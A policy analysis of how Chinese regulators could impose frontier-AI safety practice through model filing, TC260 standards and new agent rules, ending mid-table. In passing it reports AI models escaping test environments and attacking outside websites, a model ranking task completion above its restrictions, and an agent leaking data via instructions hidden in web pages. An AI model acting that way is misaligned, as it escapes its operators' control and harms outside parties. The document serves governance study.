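# How the Chinese party-state could impose safety practice on AI companies

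## The agencies, the companies and what safety practice would mean

The Chinese party-state has many ways to influence the companies that build the country's AI models. It decides which chatbots may be released to the public, writes technical standards, keeps party organisations inside firms, holds shares in some of them, buys their products, issues unwritten instructions and controls which technology may leave the country. Officials have mostly used these powers to police political speech or to help the industry grow. Abroad, however, the government has stressed that AI should always remain under human control, as in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Whether it could make Chinese companies act on that principle, by testing their strongest models for dangerous abilities and holding back the ones that fail, depends on who holds each power and what it covers.

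### The party-state and its agencies

"Party-state" means the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. In practice the party sets a direction and the ministries, which party members run, turn it into rules and orders, which can take a long time. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that months then passed without clear signs of a safety institution connected to the government.

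Several bodies can act on an AI company. They compete for influence and differ in technical expertise.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator and, under a second name, the office of a party commission. It runs the filing system, through which a developer has a public-facing generative model accepted before launch, and it can punish services that break its rules.
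- TC260, the national technical committee that drafts cybersecurity and AI safety standards, has no power to punish anyone. Its texts matter because regulators rely on them: Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk from 2024, described how the self-assessment that developers carry out for a filing largely follows a TC260 document.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes industrial policy, oversees industry standards and licenses telecom and internet businesses.
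- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and has a say over large investment projects. It signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the Carnegie Endowment reads that order as a measure of its weight.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers state research programmes and money. It led the work on the national AI plan of 2017, before CAC became the dominant regulator.
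- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports of technology. In October 2026 it proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, as Luz Ding and Mark Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. It can investigate firms and staff, inspect their devices and bar individuals from leaving the country.

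### The developers

A developer here means a company that trains its own large models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese developers into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax are also start-ups. The giants also run shopping, payment, gaming or video businesses, and officials can put pressure on them through any of these. A start-up has little besides its models, so a delayed launch or a blocked funding round can threaten the whole firm.

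The companies also differ in ownership. Alibaba and Tencent have traded on stock exchanges for years, while ByteDance remains private. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*, Moonshot is preparing to follow in the first quarter of 2027 and DeepSeek hopes to list early that year. A listing brings outside shareholders, oversight by securities regulators and duties to disclose. It also exposes a company to swings in its share price, and Z.ai's shares fell more than 85 per cent from their June peak. None of this makes spending on safety easier for an industry whose six leading companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

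The difference that matters most for safety is whether a developer releases its model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with open weights. A developer that keeps them closed sells access through its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut off users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) places the rise of open weights in the scramble that followed the American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT, both in late 2022.

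That habit has begun to weaken. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights in the autumn of 2026, according to Ding and Anderson. Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 in August, but only after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. The timing of such checks matters because nobody can recall weights once others have copies. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

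80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models now score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model will appear in a Chinese model within about half a year, and quite possibly in one that anyone can download.

### One word for safety and security

Official Chinese documents on AI risk use the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese name of the Ministry of State Security, in the word for cybersecurity and in the title of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. Translators have to choose one meaning or use both words. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "Safety/Security" to describe model tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under MIIT. A new *anquan* rule may therefore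 concern leaked personal data, banned speech, hacking or a model that escapes its operators, and readers can tell which only from the rule's text.

Two of these meanings, content control and frontier risk, need to be kept separate. Content control means rules on what a model may say or show, above all on political subjects. A chatbot fails at content control if it gives a user a forbidden account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Frontier risk means the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, either because people misuse them for cyber, biological or chemical attacks or because operators lose control of them. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model broke out of the testing environment. It did not go on to attack other companies' websites, but it had acted outside its operators' limits, which is the beginning of a loss of control.

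Tests for content and tests for loss of control have little in common. To check content, an examiner asks the model a list of sensitive questions and counts the unacceptable answers. To check for loss of control, an examiner gives the model tools, a task and a boundary, then watches what it does when the boundary gets in the way of the task. A model can answer every question acceptably and still cross the boundary. There is some overlap, since a refusal to explain nerve agents looks much like a refusal to discuss Taiwan, and developers can train both by similar methods. But a regulator who has only seen refusals knows very little about what the model could do with a network connection.

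The Carnegie Endowment found that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control before late 2022. Senior academics and experts close to the government have since begun to discuss catastrophic risks, including loss of human control.

### The parts of safety practice

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce frontier risk. It starts with dangerous-capability tests, which measure what harmful things a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do them, such as break into a network or guide a novice towards a pathogen. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a disguised one, so a tester who stops at the first refusal hasn't established what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by outside experts, therefore scores how openly companies describe their methods for drawing out these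 abilities, as well as the tests themselves.

To set a release threshold, a company decides in advance which test results would make it delay, restrict or cancel a launch. Without a threshold, nobody has to act on a worrying score.

Safeguards are measures that make a harmful ability harder to use, such as refusal training, filters on a company's servers, or the removal of dangerous material from the training data. Moonshot removed cyber-related data, but it took a test to show how much cyber ability remained. Alex Colville reported in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key measure of that ability.

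Containment limits which networks, accounts and files a model can reach while its developer trains, tests or uses it. Incident reporting means telling the authorities, and preferably other developers, when one of these protections fails.

Outsiders can do part of this work. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large improvements over earlier models, but also cases where the model put finishing a task above its restrictions. Open weights make such scrutiny easier. Assessing a model after its release can inform users and shame the developer, but it cannot stop the launch.

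### Five questions for every lever

A lever is any formal or informal power the party-state can use to change what a company does. Whether a lever could bring about safety practice depends on the answers to five questions.

1. At what point in a model's life does it bite? In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that models of theirs had got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Accidents like these can happen during testing, before any public launch, so a check at launch comes too late for them. A check after the release of open weights has almost nothing left to stop.
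2. What does it let the state learn? Officials might receive a form that the company filled in, a set of test results, access to the model itself, or word from someone inside the firm. A form is the easiest of these to write around.
3. What sanction stands behind it? A blocked launch or a lost government contract costs a developer money at once, whereas advice moves only the companies that already wanted to follow it.
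4. Who operates it? The power to demand a biological-risk test is worth little in an office where nobody can tell a good test from a bad one.
5. Has anyone used it for frontier risk? Ng pointed out that regulators could add questions about biological weapons to the self-assessment they already require. That was a claim about what the machinery allows, and evidence that an agency has actually done such a thing should count for much more.

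### What Chinese developers disclose

In its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The grades run from A+ to F. Anthropic, the highest scorer, appears for comparison.

| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
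| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

Western companies also got low marks. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral failed overall, and Mistral finished below DeepSeek. The differences between areas in the Chinese companies' marks are more informative. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and the marking of AI-generated output, and both beat Meta there. DeepSeek got D- grades for current harms and information sharing and failed everything else. All three failed risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside checks before launch. These results are roughly what one would expect of companies whose regulators examine outputs closely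 and ask less about capabilities.

None of the three companies has published a safety framework, which would set out its thresholds. The institute attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative, and it criticised all three for leaving catastrophic risk to government guidance. These findings are damning for the companies' own record, but they also suggest that the companies might change their practices if the government changed its guidance.

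A second measure covers more developers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters story of 9 October 2026, reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them. For nine models, or 1.1 per cent of those reviewed, the result was available at or before launch.

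The percentages make the companies' safety practice look worse than it is, partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers included 116 research models along with 741 product models, and did not apply a flagship's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tests one flagship and ships it in ten sizes would score one out of ten. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name and divide their models differently. The Reuters story had no equivalent count for American developers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some major launches.

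Whatever the denominator, the firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The bar for the 31 positive cases was low, since a result on toxic language or privacy was enough.

Companies may do more safety work than they disclose. DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and has internal systems for managing risk, but SemiAnalysis did not count general statements of that kind as results. Z.ai, unlike Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for reducing threats from models used internally. Both assessments also predate the autumn of 2026, when Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced offensive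 cyber abilities.

Regulators may know more than the public does, because developers must run many tests and submit the results before a release. But those results may contain little about frontier risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies spend the overwhelming majority of this testing time on political and social content.

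## Registering a model before public release

The testing Sheehan described is part of the filing system. A developer tests its own model, reports the results to CAC, gives officials access to the model and waits for them to accept it. CAC built the procedure to keep forbidden content from users in China. Whether it could also stop the release of a dangerous model depends on what the test measures and which models have to take it.

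### From algorithm registry to model filing

CAC first required companies to file their algorithms in March 2022. The rules from that month cover software that recommends videos, ranks search results, filters content, makes scheduling decisions or generates text and images, according to the law firm Han Kun's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Services must file if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", the official phrase for the ability to shape what many people think or move them to act together.

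Article 24 of those rules gave a company ten working days after launching a service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a few other details. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, points out in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that a deadline after the launch suits a register better than a licence. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process between April and June 2024. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning computer-generated text, voices, images and virtual people, took effect in January 2023 and extended the duty to firms that supply the technology behind a service. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its public app and website and once for products it sells to businesses.

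Chatbots now come under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. An early draft would have required all of companies' training data to comply with the government's information controls. That would have set Chinese developers back by months, because they had trained their models on the same foreign websites as everyone else. The final text held companies responsible for what their models produced, and only where the general public could see it, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times report published in The Star.

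Article 17 of the Measures repeats the 2022 requirements for a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but in practice CAC set up a second, much more demanding procedure for generative models. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal law-making might follow later.

### The steps of a filing

The lawyers' accounts differ in places, and several warned that the procedure kept changing. The outline below describes it as it was in 2024, with later details where they exist.

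1. The company works out whether it must file. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. An app that only calls a model somebody else has filed needs a lighter registration with the local cyberspace office.
2. It talks to that office. Beijing's has a telephone line for "consultation and acceptance" of filings, whose number appears in Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). What officials advise at this stage largely stays between them and the companies. The lawyers disagreed even about who makes the first move: some said that the company applies, others that CAC asks for a filing once the ordinary algorithm registration is complete.
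3. The company tests its model and writes a self-assessment. With the report it submits its service agreement, its rules for the workers who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. Some lawyers said that provincial officials then question the model themselves, others that they merely forward the papers to CAC in Beijing. CAC may also have hired outside agencies to do the testing.
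5. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they try again, for as many rounds as it takes. Once CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name, and the company must display the model's name and filing number in its product.

On 9 November 2026 CAC moved the filings for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain to a single website and switched off the old algorithm filing system, according to its notice of that day. The notice is about the website, so the two reviews behind the filings may well remain separate.

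Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, which is how a licence works. Both may be right about different companies, since an app built on someone else's model is much easier to register than the model itself. Sheehan's description fits a developer's own chatbot better, because officials examine it before launch and can keep it offline by never approving it.

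It is hard to tell how often regulators reject a model, because the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes only successful filings and a company that falls short can adjust its model and apply again. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent had completed a filing, but 60 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted a public launch.

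CAC pursues companies that skip the procedure. In April 2026 it opened a campaign against abuses of AI applications and made missing filings and registrations a priority of the first stage. During that stage officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law firm's guide on Mondaq. That figure covers every kind of violation in the campaign, so the number of unfiled services is smaller.

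The register has grown quickly. By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245 services and 955 applications, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026). The 2024 totals are the 2025 totals minus the additions made in 2025.

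| Date | Services filed with CAC | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color cautions that these figures count services and applications, so they don't show how many models or companies China has. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, another law firm, reports in its guide *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) that the assistants in Mercedes-Benz and Volvo cars have also gone through the procedure. Only a small fraction of the entries can be frontier models.

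### What the test contains

Two documents set out the self-assessment. The standards committee TC260 published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025 as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. State institutes, universities and companies drafted both documents. Alibaba Cloud helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

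Both list the same 31 risks, in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of the state to pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are wrongs against individuals, such as defamation or breach of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical or financial information.

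No item on the list names biological, chemical or cyber weapons, or covers what a model might do with tools and a network connection. An examiner could probably fail an answer that gave a recipe for a nerve agent, either as a threat to national security or as content that other laws prohibit, but would still be judging the text rather than the model's abilities.

The developer writes three banks of its own test questions and must update them at least once a month. The first needs at least 2,000 questions designed to elicit the 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The second needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and the third needs at least 500 that it must not refuse. The third bank has to cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, along with subjects such as gender and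 health, so a chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail.

| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
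| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The numbers are the same in both documents, but their legal status has changed. Under the main text of the 2025 standard, providers "shall" meet the 90 per cent mark, while the question banks and sample sizes have moved to an appendix for reference. The standard as a whole is recommended rather than mandatory. But its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports, so a company that wants CAC's acceptance has good reason to treat the appendix as compulsory.

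Under the 2024 document, a developer could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did the work itself, three senior people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report. A developer that failed an item could explain the failure, describe its plan for correcting it and report that it met the requirements in part. The document left officials to decide how to handle such a report.

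### The sentence on long-term risks

TC260's 2024 document contained one sentence on frontier risk. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to pay attention to the danger that people would use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The sentence was in chapter 4, among the general provisions, but the safety assessment only had to cover chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore run every required test and file a signed report without assessing any of those dangers.

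The 2025 standard omits the sentence without replacing it or giving a reason. It adds other security measures, such as regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The omission did not remove any tests, because none had depended on the sentence, but officials who want to ask a developer about biological weapons no longer have the obvious passage to cite. TC260 has returned to the subject in other documents that are not part of the filing test.

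### What a 90 per cent pass rate proves

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 questions from its bank and its staff mark the answers. The model passes if at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable, so it fails if more than 100 are unacceptable.

Those 100 failures could all be on the same few subjects. If the bank holds 2,000 questions, including 50 on inciting separatism, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that got all of these wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail completely on four such subjects and still reach 90 per cent, because neither document sets a separate pass mark for each risk. CAC's own testers may well be stricter about the subjects they care about. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the official tests to focus on content, though CAC has not published what its testers ask.

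A model that gives no bad answers to 1,000 test questions may still give some to users. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the questions are a fair random sample of those that users might ask, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, which could still mean about 3,000 bad answers in a million questions of the same kind. With the same confidence, a clean record on 25 questions about a single subject rules out only failure rates above roughly 11 per cent.

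A 90 per cent pass mark can be good enough for content control. To the censors, one forbidden answer about Tiananmen does little harm. The harm grows with the number of people who see such answers, so halving the failure rate roughly halves the problem. The mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. On a live service, the company must check what users type, suspend those who keep trying to get forbidden content and employ people to monitor the results. If a forbidden answer still gets through, the company can block it the next day and CAC can punish the company.

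A model might give a working answer to a request for help with a biological weapon once in every 10,000 attempts. A test of 1,000 such requests would miss this about nine times out of ten. The developer would need about 30,000 requests without a failure to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000. Even then, the figure would hold only for requests like those in the sample, and a person who wants the answer will rephrase, split the task into innocent-looking parts and keep going until something works. One success may be all he needs. If he has downloaded the weights, he can also strip out the refusals.

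### Where the filing system does not reach

The scope of the Interim Measures leaves out several of the places where frontier risk arises.

Developers train a model before they register it. Under Article 2, the Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer may have to show later that it filtered its training data, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to start a large training run, or to give a half-finished model tools and network access in an internal experiment. The American incidents of summer 2026 happened at this stage.

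A company that deploys a model only for its own staff is also exempt from the Measures in principle, according to Mondaq. The exemption makes sense for a chatbot that answers questions about holiday entitlements, but it also covers a developer that uses its strongest unreleased model to work on its own code, with access to its own systems.

It is unclear whether services for businesses count as public, because the Measures do not define "the public". Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe a narrow reading, which excludes a service that a fixed group of business customers use internally. They also describe a wide reading, which includes a standard product that any business can buy and a model that customers build into products for outsiders. Bit Wise heard that officials had applied the rules to some products for business users only, so a developer cannot rely on the narrow reading.

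A service for users abroad needs no filing if the Chinese public cannot use it. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for CAC's decision at home.

Open weights are the largest gap in the filing rules. The rules apply to services, and a model file on a download site does not serve the Chinese public in the way a chatbot does. Until recently Chinese regulation mostly affected online services inside the country, as Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) observes, while companies treated releases on international platforms as research tools. Someone who downloads an unfiled model and offers it to the Chinese public from their own servers will usually have to file it, according to Mondaq. But by then the weights are already public, and users in other countries don't have to file. DeepSeek and MiniMax did complete a registration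 before releasing models abroad in October 2026, as Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports, but under the rules on technology exports.

CAC has extended the filing system to a new kind of product, AI assistants that run on phones. In September 2026 it listed assistants for phones from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). The 2025 standard already required a model on a device to have a built-in module that reviews its output, keeps logs and receives new keyword lists. These products all serve the Chinese public, so the extension stayed within the Measures.

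### Could the same procedure test for frontier risk?

Ng remarks that regulators could add biological weapons to the self-assessment. China already requires developers to test their models for 31 content risks, using thousands of questions, and to get signatures from senior managers. A state that can enforce these requirements could surely make the same companies test for biological or cyber risks too.

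Article 17 requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and leaves its contents to be set elsewhere. The drafters removed the sentence on long-term risks without changing the law, and they could restore it, with a test attached, in the same way. The companies have staff who prepare filings, and officials have accounts on unreleased models. CAC can also withhold its acceptance, which prevents a developer from launching in China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasted China's rules, which emphasize information control and data protection, with a Californian law that requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths. Little in the Chinese procedure itself would prevent CAC from asking for similar plans.

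It would be easier for CAC to ask for plans and test results than to find people who could judge them. An official with the list of 31 risks can tell whether an answer about Taiwan is acceptable, but only a specialist can tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work or whether a model has found a usable flaw in a network. CAC could borrow specialists, as it may already do for content. For cyber attacks, it could turn to the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which are among the drafters of both documents. The lists of drafters include no institute for biosecurity or chemical weapons, so if CAC did convert the test, it would probably start with cyber.

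The number of filings is a smaller obstacle to frontier testing than it seems, because few developers make models that need it. CAC processed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day, and a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up. It was considering tiers, with only high-risk models facing the full procedure. Such tiers would suit frontier testing well, since a car's voice assistant, for example, does not need a biological test.

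Keeping the test questions secret is a harder problem. At present each developer writes its own questions, holds the answers and sends the set to the authorities. Thousands of people can see these sets without much danger, because they consist largely of things that most adults in China already know not to say. But a good test of biological knowledge needs correct answers to questions close to the real obstacles in making a weapon, and a collection of those would be useful to an attacker.

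Developers also train on their own test questions. The 2025 standard suggests that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, then test again. For content control, this is a reasonable way to teach a chatbot what to refuse. But it would ruin a test of dangerous ability, because the model would learn to refuse the questions in the bank while keeping the knowledge behind them. The state would have to hold the test material itself, give it to a small number of cleared examiners, and insist on a version of the model without its refusals, since test accounts on a finished chatbot would not be enough. This is possible for a government with large security services, but it would require building an institution, which is much more than adding a 32nd risk to the list.

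Even a better test would come late in a model's development. CAC sees a model when its developer wants to launch it in China. By then the model has finished most of its training, the developer may have been using it internally for months, and its weights may already be on a download site. Later versions get even less attention, since under the standard developers need only do another in-house assessment after an important update. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, doubted in its introduction that the stricter measures could be enforced when Chinese developers compete so hard and release new versions so fast.

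DeepSeek has since set a threshold for releasing model weights, a step the filing system misses. According to Actualno, a report on DeepSeek's website said the company might withhold the weights of a model at or above the frontier in a dangerous area unless an internal analysis documented a margin of safety. Its four areas of concern include cyber crime, chemical and biological risks, and loss of human control. DeepSeek set this policy itself and can change it without official approval. Still, the policy suggests that it is practical for a Chinese developer to check a model before releasing its weights.

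CAC could make a cyber examination a compulsory part of the filing by having the standard revised. To require the examination before a developer uses a model internally or publishes the weights, the seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures would have to amend Article 2, or another agency would have to act under its own powers.

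## Technical standards and the rules on AI agents

Chinese agencies can revise a technical standard without changing any law, so they could easily add tests for frontier risk. Most standards are voluntary, and companies can easily ignore them unless an agency or a customer ties them to something the company needs, such as a filing, a contract or the right to sell a product. During 2026 several agencies issued or announced standards and rules for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of these documents mention loss of control, but so far they require developers to do very little about it.

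### How a standard becomes an obligation

TC260's working groups, which bring together officials, state institutes, universities and companies, do most of the drafting. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by the European standards expert posted to China, the committee met in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April for a plenary session, nine working-group meetings and six technical exchanges. The agenda published by SESEC (2026) lists a deputy director of CAC among the opening speakers. The working groups discussed standards at every stage, from proposals to drafts out for comment.

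Companies write much of the text of China's technical standards. More than 30 bodies, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and the business-software firm Inspur, worked on eight recent national standards for how agents identify and call on one another. The state-run China Electronics Standardization Institute led the work. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) cites an Inspur representative as saying that the firm had turned its experience of agent design and safety governance into clauses. Company involvement gives officials expertise they lack, and the resulting rules are usually practical. But a company that helps draft a standard can also object to a test it expects to fail, long before outsiders see a draft.

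The eight documents are marked GB/Z, which means they are guidance and rank below recommended standards, marked GB/T. Only standards marked GB alone are mandatory. TC260 also publishes practice guidelines, which it can finish faster but which are not binding.

A voluntary standard can still gain force in several ways. CAC gave force to the content standard for generative AI by relying on it in filings. A customer can write a standard into a contract, so that a supplier who falls short is in breach. A ministry can cite a standard in a regulation. The state can also replace a recommended standard with a mandatory one. In June 2026, for example, the Standardization Administration of China ordered a mandatory standard on the fitting of orthopaedic supports to replace a recommended one from 2024. The state could in principle do the same for AI.

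### The agent standard, from warning to order

The standard that matters most for frontier risk grew out of security concerns about one product, OpenClaw. This agent spread quickly among Chinese users early in 2026, and it could leak data if someone hid instructions for it in a web page. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, describes the official response. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, followed in mid-March. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a serious warning titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the product's name. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw.

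On 20 March TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9. Until then, AI safety had been handled by a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies. WG9's chairman, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. At the first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results.

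The priorities that TC260 published on 4 April are less ambitious. They cover the grading of AI applications by risk, assessments of how mature a company's security is, human-like chat services, agent safety, guardrails, and data protection. Dangerous-capability tests and open weights are not on the list, although work on agents or guardrails could lead to such tests. AI Safety in China expects WG9 to revise TC260's January 2025 plan for AI safety standards. That plan predates the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the non-binding guidance of September 2025 that names loss of control. The revised plan would show more clearly whether WG9 means to write tests for frontier models.

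TC260 then published a 90-page study of agents. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the study divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats. Most are everyday failures, such as leaked data or an agent using a tool without permission. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene in a running system. TC260 proposed eight new standards, wanted six of them within one to two years, and listed a basic security framework first.

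On 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) commissioned 29 mandatory standards. The first on the list is for AI agents, and the rest cover products such as heated tobacco, saws, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. CAC is responsible for the agent standard, and TC260 will organise the work. The drafters named so far are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT. None is a leading model developer, though others may join them.

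The drafters have 18 months, the longest period on the list, so the agent standard is due at the end of December 2027. The content standard took effect just over six months after publication. If the agent standard follows a similar schedule, companies would first have to comply in the summer of 2028. If Chinese models still trail American ones by about half a year then, the standard will first apply to models about as strong as American models from around the start of 2028, which do not exist yet.

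The order gives the standard a title, a number and a deadline, but no requirements. The official English title is "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", and the word "application" may matter. A standard for applications would naturally cover agents that companies sell or use. It might not cover an unreleased model that a developer is testing on its own network, which is where the American escapes of 2026 began. But Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). Her agency is in charge of the standard, so someone there will presumably want it to cover containment.

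Regulators can also drop demanding requirements between the draft and the final text. In December 2025 CAC proposed that a person should take over the conversation when a user of an AI companion seemed suicidal. The final rules of April 2026 require the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or an emergency contact. AI Safety in China had predicted that CAC would drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale. An equivalent duty for agents, such as keeping a person ready to stop every high-risk action, would be expensive and open to the same objection about scale.

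TC260 is issuing advisory guidelines while the mandatory standard is in preparation. Its practice guideline of 1 July covers the assessment, deployment, operation and retirement of agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as a way to help people and organisations comply with existing cybersecurity and data laws. A second guideline, on security when agents interact, was open for comment from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). The mandatory standard could draw on both guidelines.

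### What binds today and what is planned

| Measure | Responsible body | Date | Status | What it contains on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | National legislature | In force 1 January 2026 | Law | More risk monitoring and safety oversight by the state |
| AI ethics review measures | MIIT and nine other bodies | 2 April 2026 | Binding rules | Review of projects before they proceed, with extra review for some high-risk ones |
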